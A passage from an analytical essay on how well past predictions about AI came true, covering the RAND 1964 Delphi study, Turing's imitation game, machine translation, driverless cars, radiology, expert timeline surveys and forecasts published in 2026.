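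Penrose also offered a chess position as evidence that computers lack understanding. White can draw easily by keeping a wall of pawns intact, but Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, captured a rook, opened the wall and lost. The mistake showed a weakness in one program but had no connection with Gödel's theorem, because chess has a finite number of positions and a large enough computer could play it perfectly.

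### Recent doubts about AI and mathematics

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The phrase became shorthand for the view that such models only repeat their training data. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

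Sceptics who suspected AI of repeating known results were sometimes right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. He later deleted the post. The model had found answers that other people had already published, as Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that such an extraordinary claim needed close checking, and he was right about this one. But the episode was a poor guide to what came next, because seven months later an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that was still open.

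Some people now cite an exchange from September 2024 as a failed prediction by Marcus. According to Häggström, Marcus rebuked an employee of the company for presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a goal for AI, and called this "misleading". On this account, Marcus was objecting to how a company presented its goals, and he neither gave a date nor said that AI would never find a proof. Häggström quotes only that one word, which is not enough to show that Marcus made a failed prediction.

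The objection was also reasonable at the time. OpenAI had just released o1, and Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2024), compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The model could reach a correct solution with plenty of hints, but did not come up with the key ideas itself. Even Romero (2024), who welcomed the model as a new paradigm in *OpenAI o1*, mentioned a solution to the Riemann hypothesis only as a joke. If Marcus meant that no proof was close, he was wrong by late 2026, as was nearly everyone else.

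Experts kept underestimating the pace almost until the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026. In August, after Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%, Scientific American quoted the opinion that "there is no pathway" from such approaches to the bigger problem. That may still be true, because the proof used a different method, but it didn't imply that the hypothesis would remain unproved for years. In October, according to Häggström, Tao suggested 2050 as the date for a proof.

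Marcus has since focused on whether success in mathematics will carry over to other work. The day after OpenAI released its hundreds of results, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or merely a clever use of Lean and synthetic training data in a field where computers can check answers. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its methods or its failure rate. The failure rate became known within days, but outsiders still know little about the methods.

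Marcus developed the argument in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but thought current AI could not have achieved it without Alpöge. He also pointed out that the work drew on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, and that medicine and business have no equivalent. He says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

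That prediction has done well so far, since AI has produced its most striking discoveries in mathematics. The claim about Alpöge is plausible for this proof, by Alpöge's own account. It is weaker as a general limit on AI, because most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt with no mathematician steering. Marcus may also overstate Lean's role. He calls it a solving system, but it mainly checked the steps that Claude wrote, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof.

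Marcus also objected that a proof of 250,000 pages is hardly elegant. That figure came from Alpöge, who admitted the next day that it was a joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages, so Marcus's objection still applies.

Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which he saw as an amazing use of brute force that did not lead to much else. In a September statement quoted by Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but he meant that his profession had to rethink its future. Buckmaster's use of the comparison fits better, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can do much besides the task that made the news.

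## Which other predictions of what AI would do came true?

AI can now do most of what forecasters predicted, but it usually took decades longer than they expected, as it did with mathematics. Famous predictions are a poor sample for checking this pattern, because people like to repeat the ones that failed badly. Lists of achievements for which experts predicted dates are a fairer sample, and two survive from the field's early decades.

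### The RAND panel of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) organised six panels at the RAND Corporation on subjects from automation to war. They used a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. They sent out questionnaires in four rounds about two months apart, and 82 of the about 150 people they approached answered at least one. The date for each development is the median of the years by which the experts gave it an even chance of happening.

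The table covers the automation panel's AI items and a few closely related ones. The list is in date order, so where only an item's position in it is known, the table gives a range of dates.

| Development | Expected | Reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office automation displaces a quarter of the workforce | 1974–79 | No displacement on that scale | Not yet |
| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | 1974–79 | 2000s | Late |
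| Libraries that find and copy material automatically | 1974–79 | 1990s, with the web | Late |
| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–79 | 1973, with the Lexis service | On time |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About 2016 | Late |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by managers and planners | 1979 | Depends on what counts as a decision | Too vague to judge |
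| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | 1972, for abdominal pain | Early |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–90 | Single chores only, such as vacuuming | Not yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023, for questions in words | Late |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020, for cars without drivers | Late |
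| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants help paralysed people, but do not extend intelligence | Not yet |

Ten of these predictions are clear enough to judge, and only two came true by their date. If each had an even chance of doing so, about five should have. Two or fewer would come true about one time in eighteen if the predictions were independent, but slow progress in AI would delay several at once, which makes a low count more likely. The count is therefore only moderate evidence of overconfidence. The length of the delays is better evidence, especially the roughly forty years for translation.

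The prediction about IQ tests has the clearest threshold. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests, and the median answer was 1995. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, the median moved to 1990. The new wording made the forecast easier to judge but much less ambitious.

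In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test, and it scored 155. Diagrams were harder, and misread images still cause most of the leading models' errors on easy questions. Across several panels, Gordon and Helmer found that the year by which experts were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave even odds. By that ratio, the panel would have been 90% confident of having the IQ machine by about 2011, which was still twelve years too early.

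The experts were also too optimistic about space. Their forecasts included a permanent base on the moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The population panel's estimate was too low. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. The experts were therefore too optimistic about AI partly because they were too optimistic about technology in general, in a decade when governments were spending heavily on it.

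### The product list of 1973

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of various imagined products would appear. The four researchers, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, described the study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). Forty-one experts took part, and the article gives the dates they expected for prototypes. One of the products, computer-controlled artificial organs, is mainly a medical device. The other eight are AI:

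| Product | Prototype expected | Reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | 1975 for fingerprints; 2010s for faces | On time |
| Factory robot that coordinates eye and hand | About 1980 | About 1980, for narrow jobs | On time |
| Automatic diagnosis from tests and patients' answers | About 1980 | 1970s, for single complaints | On time |
| Order taker that understands speech | About 1980 | 1990s | Late |
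| Universal game player | 1980 | 2017, for three board games | Late |
| System that monitors information and draws its own inferences | Early 1980s | 2020s | Late |
| Tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | 2020s | Late |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as well as a typist | Mid-1980s | 2016 | Late |

All eight products now exist in some form, so the experts chose well. Three arrived on time, partly because only a prototype was needed. Around 1980, for example, General Motors had robots that used cameras to pick metal castings off a conveyor belt. Those robots had eye–hand coordination, but the article describes a robot that could inspect and assemble products in a wide variety of factories.

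The five late products needed a machine to handle ordinary speech, or a wide range of subjects, or both. In 1974 a voice typewriter could reliably recognise 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. The experts expected one that kept up with normal speech and made no more errors than a typist. In 2016 Microsoft reported a system that got 5.9% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. The universal game player was supposed to learn a new game by having someone explain it, as a person does. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, but programmers had to supply the rules as code. The best evidence for the tutor is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), which found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from an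 AI tutor as in a well-taught class.

Firschein and colleagues knew that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to work out what "it" means in a story about a car that runs over a toy in a driveway. If "it" had to be repaved, the word meant the driveway; if "it" should not have been there, the word probably meant the toy. They had no general method for giving a machine such knowledge, yet the experts still expected a near-human tutor within about ten years. The article also mentions a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the longer term, which fits these results well.

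Asking better experts might have helped, but they are hard to identify. Gordon and Helmer had suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question. Firschein and colleagues tried this and found that experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most people were rated "moderately expert".

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing made a testable prediction about conversation. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would pass for the human at least 30% of the time.

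Programs were nowhere near this in 2000. At a contest that year, judges were right about 91% of the time after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London, just over the threshold. But it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which could excuse most of its mistakes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, provide much stronger evidence. In two controlled experiments, participants talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, passed for the human 56% of the time. In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a similar result in Finnish,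 which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games (47%), which is clearly below 70% even allowing for the small number of games.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier studies did not follow Turing's instructions precisely. When the researchers followed them with GPT-4, only one participant mistook the model for a person. This result is a good reason not to treat a short chat as proof of humanlike intelligence. It matters less for Turing's prediction, because he specified five minutes, and GPT-4 is older than the model that did best in Jones and Bergen's experiments. The prediction came true in 2025, 25 years late, or 14 years late if Goostman counts.

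Turing's 30% threshold is low enough that a simple program can come close to it. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, and participants took it for the human 23% of the time.

Turing also predicted that the machine would have about a billion binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes. Many home computers had that much in 2000, so this part of his forecast was accurate. But the programs that eventually succeeded needed far more. The version of Llama that Jones and Bergen used has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing predicted.

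### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the sentences were chosen to fit these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that within five years, and perhaps three, machines might well be translating in "important functional areas of several languages".

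They were not doing so by 1959. In 1966 an American committee known as ALPAC reported that no useful system was in prospect. It also found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

Dostert's prediction about machine translation came true about a decade late if rough translations count, and about six decades late if they had to be fluent. From 1970 the US Air Force used a program called Systran to translate Russian scientific papers into rough English that specialists could follow. From 1977 Canada's weather service used a program to translate its forecasts into French, which worked well because forecasts use few words and simple sentences. Scientific papers and weather forecasts are functional areas, and arguably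 important ones. Fluent translation of general text came only with neural networks trained on huge collections of human translations, which Google began using in its translation service in 2016.

### The Fifth Generation and Kurzweil's list

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The machines were to reason from large stores of facts, converse in ordinary language and translate. By 1992 the project had built fast parallel computers for logical reasoning, but nothing that could converse or translate, and the government offered the software free. Machines with these abilities arrived about thirty years after the deadline and worked by learning from text, which the project had not planned to do.

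A less ambitious approach did better in the same decade. The history Muehlhauser quotes describes R1, an expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. It required information only about the company's own products, and it could be built before machines were able to converse.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, published one of the longest lists of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with separate chapters for 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. But volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated under half of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true, and more than half of the 2019 predictions false.

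One reason for the gap is that Kurzweil often predicted how people would live as well as what machines could do. He wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software was on sale by then, but most people kept typing. He also expected intelligent roads to be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, and they were not. He did better in predicting that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, and that experts would not accept them. The reports about the chatbot Eugene Goostman fit that prediction.

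### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, by 2017. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so Brin was about three years too early. Elon Musk was much further off. In April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla did not carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the car.

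Sceptics also made wrong predictions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its self-driving cars were driving on public roads in California. The economists may have been right that the task couldn't be reduced to rules, but the cars got much of what they needed from examples and sensors.

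Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence that they drive well on the roads where they operate. But the same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. No driverless service yet comes close to covering all the roads a human can drive.

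### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

Hospitals still want radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

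AI has become very useful for the narrower task of reading scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%.

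The trial does not show that AI beats radiologists, because radiologists were involved in both groups. It also covers only one kind of scan, while radiologists interpret many kinds, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton's remark has not come true as a forecast about the whole profession. Making scans cheaper to read may even increase demand for them, and so increase the work left for people.

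### "Any work" and "few compartments of intellect"

Simon's forecast that machines would be capable of any work by 1980 is the broadest of all, and it has not come true. The best measure for work done on a computer is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as much as the other leading models it listed.

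At that pace the index may soon be too easy, but it leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on dealing with people. Robots weld car bodies and move goods in factories and warehouses, which engineers can arrange to suit them. No robot can yet do an ordinary week's work as a plumber, a nurse or a builder. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough surroundings. He was right about which work would resist automation longest, but wrong that machines would be technically capable of doing it by 1980.

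Minsky predicted in 1967 that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. This forecast, which covered only thinking, had plainly failed by the late 1990s, when computers could play chess but could not hold a conversation or summarise a newspaper article. Machines now write programs, translate, tutor and prove theorems, and it is hard to name an intellectual field in which they do nothing useful. If being useful in a field is enough, the forecast came true about thirty years late. Minsky also expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved". That part is too vague to judge, because the best system fails more than half of a set of freelance projects and people can reasonably disagree about whether the problem has been substantially solved.

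### Did tasks with checkable answers arrive first?

Tasks with checkable answers did not always come first, although automatic checking helps developers train models, as it did in mathematics. Fingerprint matching and chess, which have checkable answers, did come early. But fluent translation arrived by about 2016, even though most sentences have many good translations and no program can reliably pick the best one. Models could pass for people in conversation in March 2025, several months before they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are much easier to judge.

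As with the exceptions to Moravec's paradox, the supply of examples explains these cases better, because models had far more conversation and translated text to imitate than detailed proofs. Checkable answers became more important with the reasoning models of 2024, and models then advanced in mathematics from competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about two years. But AI also improved at work that has no automatic check. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the projects, rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Some of that improvement may come from skills such as programming, which developers can train with automatic checks.

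The harm a mistake does also matters. A crash is easy to detect, but nobody can let a car crash a million times to teach it to drive, whereas a failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time. Simulators reduce this difficulty for cars and robots, as long as they include the unusual situations, such as a closed lane, that cause trouble on real roads.

### Ability and widespread use

Several predictions look much less accurate if they are judged by when a technology became widely used instead of when it became possible. The automation questionnaire in the second round of the RAND study described a sophisticated teaching machine as one that chose its next question according to the pupil's last answer. A computer at the University of Illinois was already teaching students in the early 1960s, but software of this kind became common only about forty years later, once schools and homes had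 computers. The technical problem was nearly solved when the panel met, but the experts misjudged how long it would take for the equipment to become cheap and for teachers to want it.

The same delay occurred in medicine, for different reasons. In 1972 a program at Leeds correctly diagnosed the cause of acute abdominal pain in about 92% of cases, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor involved. Few hospitals adopted it, because someone had to enter each patient's symptoms by hand and doctors remained responsible for the decision whatever the program's diagnosis.

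## Is human-level AI always predicted to be twenty years away?

No, although about a third of published forecasts have put it roughly twenty years away. The median forecast in surveys put human-level AI about forty years away in 1972 and again in 2016, and that gap has shortened since. By November 2026, some forecasters thought AI might beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, while a larger panel of experts had given a date around 2050 that spring.

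### What a constant distance would imply

If forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away, people asked in 1970 would name 1990, people asked in 1990 would name 2010, and the median predicted date would move one year later each year. If the median stayed the same, forecasters would be getting closer to a fixed date. If it moved earlier, they would be expecting faster progress than before.

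Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good's predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed, twice the rate the saying implies. But one person's revisions are weak evidence about a whole field.

### The 1972 survey

The 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than the famous predictions, because it includes people who would never have published a date. Donald Michie reported the results in 1973. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

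The median therefore lies in the middle group. If that group's answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years ahead, or 2014.

The 27% had been proved wrong by 1992, and the next group by 2022. The largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, was right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so their answers cannot be scored. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, which leaves only individual forecasts for the more than thirty years in between.

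### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether human-level AI is always predicted to be twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 AI predictions from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's.

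Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He had to interpret other wordings. "Within forty years", for example, means 20 years ahead if read as a range and 40 if read as a deadline, so a few such decisions could create or remove a cluster at 20 years.

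He found that 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 forecasts by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). That is a large share for a ten-year window, since forecasts often differed by fifty years. But nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the window, so "always" is wrong even for this collection.

A common explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They were more concerned that experts' predictions followed almost the same pattern as everyone else's, which suggests that both groups were guessing in similar ways. They acknowledged that the experts might still have been more accurate.

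They found the same pattern in the 15 forecasts that had already failed, and concluded that newer forecasts might have the same errors. This comparison is less convincing because the sample is small and was bound to include few long-range forecasts. A forecast made in 1970 for 2030, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 18% would have done so by chance if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, so the theory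 has almost no support.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on judgement shows that people become good at a task when they repeat it often and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", the steady work that managers can schedule fairly well, from insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, without showing that it needed no new ideas.

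Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. They doubted that anyone could estimate when it would be proved, though they took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, the month after Tao had suggested 2050, which supports Armstrong and Sotala's doubt.

### Whose forecasts survive?

Muehlhauser's main criticism of the published forecasts is that too many come from the same few circles. He sorted 65 of them, from a collection that also began with the Singularity Institute's search:

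| Source of the forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| The first AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–12 | 23 |
| Everyone else | 19 |

About 70% therefore come from three sources. The futurists discussed the subject on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did, so their forecasts are not independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. But they answered much the same questions within about two years, so their forecasts are more like one survey than 23 separate pieces of evidence about how expectations change over time.

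The way the forecasts were collected may have added to the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, co-founded the institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute had also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew other people, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

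Armstrong's rules count the 1972 survey as a single forecast, although it covered roughly ten times as many people as are known to have published a date before 1980. Those who published were mostly optimists, while the typical survey respondent expected human-level AI to take about forty years. The published forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what the field believed.

The field's history also shows that human-level AI was not always predicted to be twenty years away. Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about general AI between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon, partly because the early forecasts had embarrassed them. The collection has only three forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the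 brain's computing power. In the mid-1980s, Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2020 or 2030, about forty years ahead.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about expert systems with narrow commercial uses, though people often remember the decade as a second round of broken promises about thinking machines. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The historian Daniel Crevier recalled reading at the time that broad AI might still be many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions on one task suddenly seemed close.

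Some researchers were worried even then. The term "AI winter", for a collapse in funding and interest, comes from a panel of AI scientists in 1984. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that expectations might be too high and that this could "eventually result in disaster". The disappointment that followed is a good reason to doubt vendors of new technology, but it has little bearing on forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them.

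### Surveys since 2016

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions several times, so its surveys are a better test of whether the predicted date keeps moving later. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers and repeated most of the questions from 2016 and 2022. It defined human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

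Two other sources include predictions from superforecasters, people whose past probability forecasts were accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives dates for "advanced AI" from a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most recent panel results, from April and May 2026.

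| Year | Forecasters | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | About 2014 | 42 |
| 2016 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 2046 | 24 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Panel experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
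| 2026 | Panel superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

The median predicted date moved about 47 years later between the 1972 and 2016 surveys, which were 44 years apart. Human-level AI therefore stayed nearly as far away as before, as the saying implies, but the distance was more than forty years instead of twenty. This is weak evidence, because the two surveys had different respondents and used different definitions.

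The AI Impacts surveys then broke the pattern. The median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. If researchers had kept human-level AI 45 years away, the median would have moved to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023.

These medians are less reliable than they look. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, instead of every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and at least one is a poor guide to what researchers expect.

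*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a complete curve to each set and then combine thousands of curves into one. Both steps involve choices. Because AI Impacts repeated its questions, the direction of change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single predicted year.

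The 2026 panel date should also be read with care because it is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

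The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would eventually be developed. Assuming that it is, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that the experts were less optimistic than "2050" suggests.

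The median forecast was 24 years ahead in both 2023 and 2026, which could be taken to support the saying. But the definitions differ, the AI Impacts date is not conditional, and the panel's members are not the same people. The tournament and panel superforecasters fit the saying poorly because their date moved from 2060 to 2047 in four years, though their questions were not identical either.

### The forecasts of 2026

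Over shorter periods, forecasts have moved in both directions. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that artificial general intelligence before 2029 was "substantially less likely" than it had seemed, because progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual. Many experts moved their forecasts later around then. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, opinion had already begun to move back toward earlier dates by the time one of the organisation's hosts published a video explaining the shift to later ones.

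In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power and staff slowed.

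They then forecast earlier dates. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

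A superhuman AI researcher is not necessarily human-level AI, because it could be poor at law or teaching. The closest thing to human-level AI that Lifland and colleagues forecast is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

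They then estimated the date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027.

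These methods agree fairly well but are not independent. Most depend on the same recent speed-up, much of the evidence comes from one company, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The earliest date comes from a model that had just made a serious error, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. It is reasonable to expect much faster progress than they expected in August, but their evidence is not precise enough to identify a particular month or even a year.

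The forecasting group Sentinel also moved up its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

### The case for later dates

The most common reason for expecting human-level AI later is that benchmarks measure real work poorly. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, makes this argument in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Benchmark problems are usually short and clearly stated, with answers that someone knows how to mark, while most jobs involve unclear goals, long projects and other people. In November 2026 the best AI system still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though those projects were well defined.

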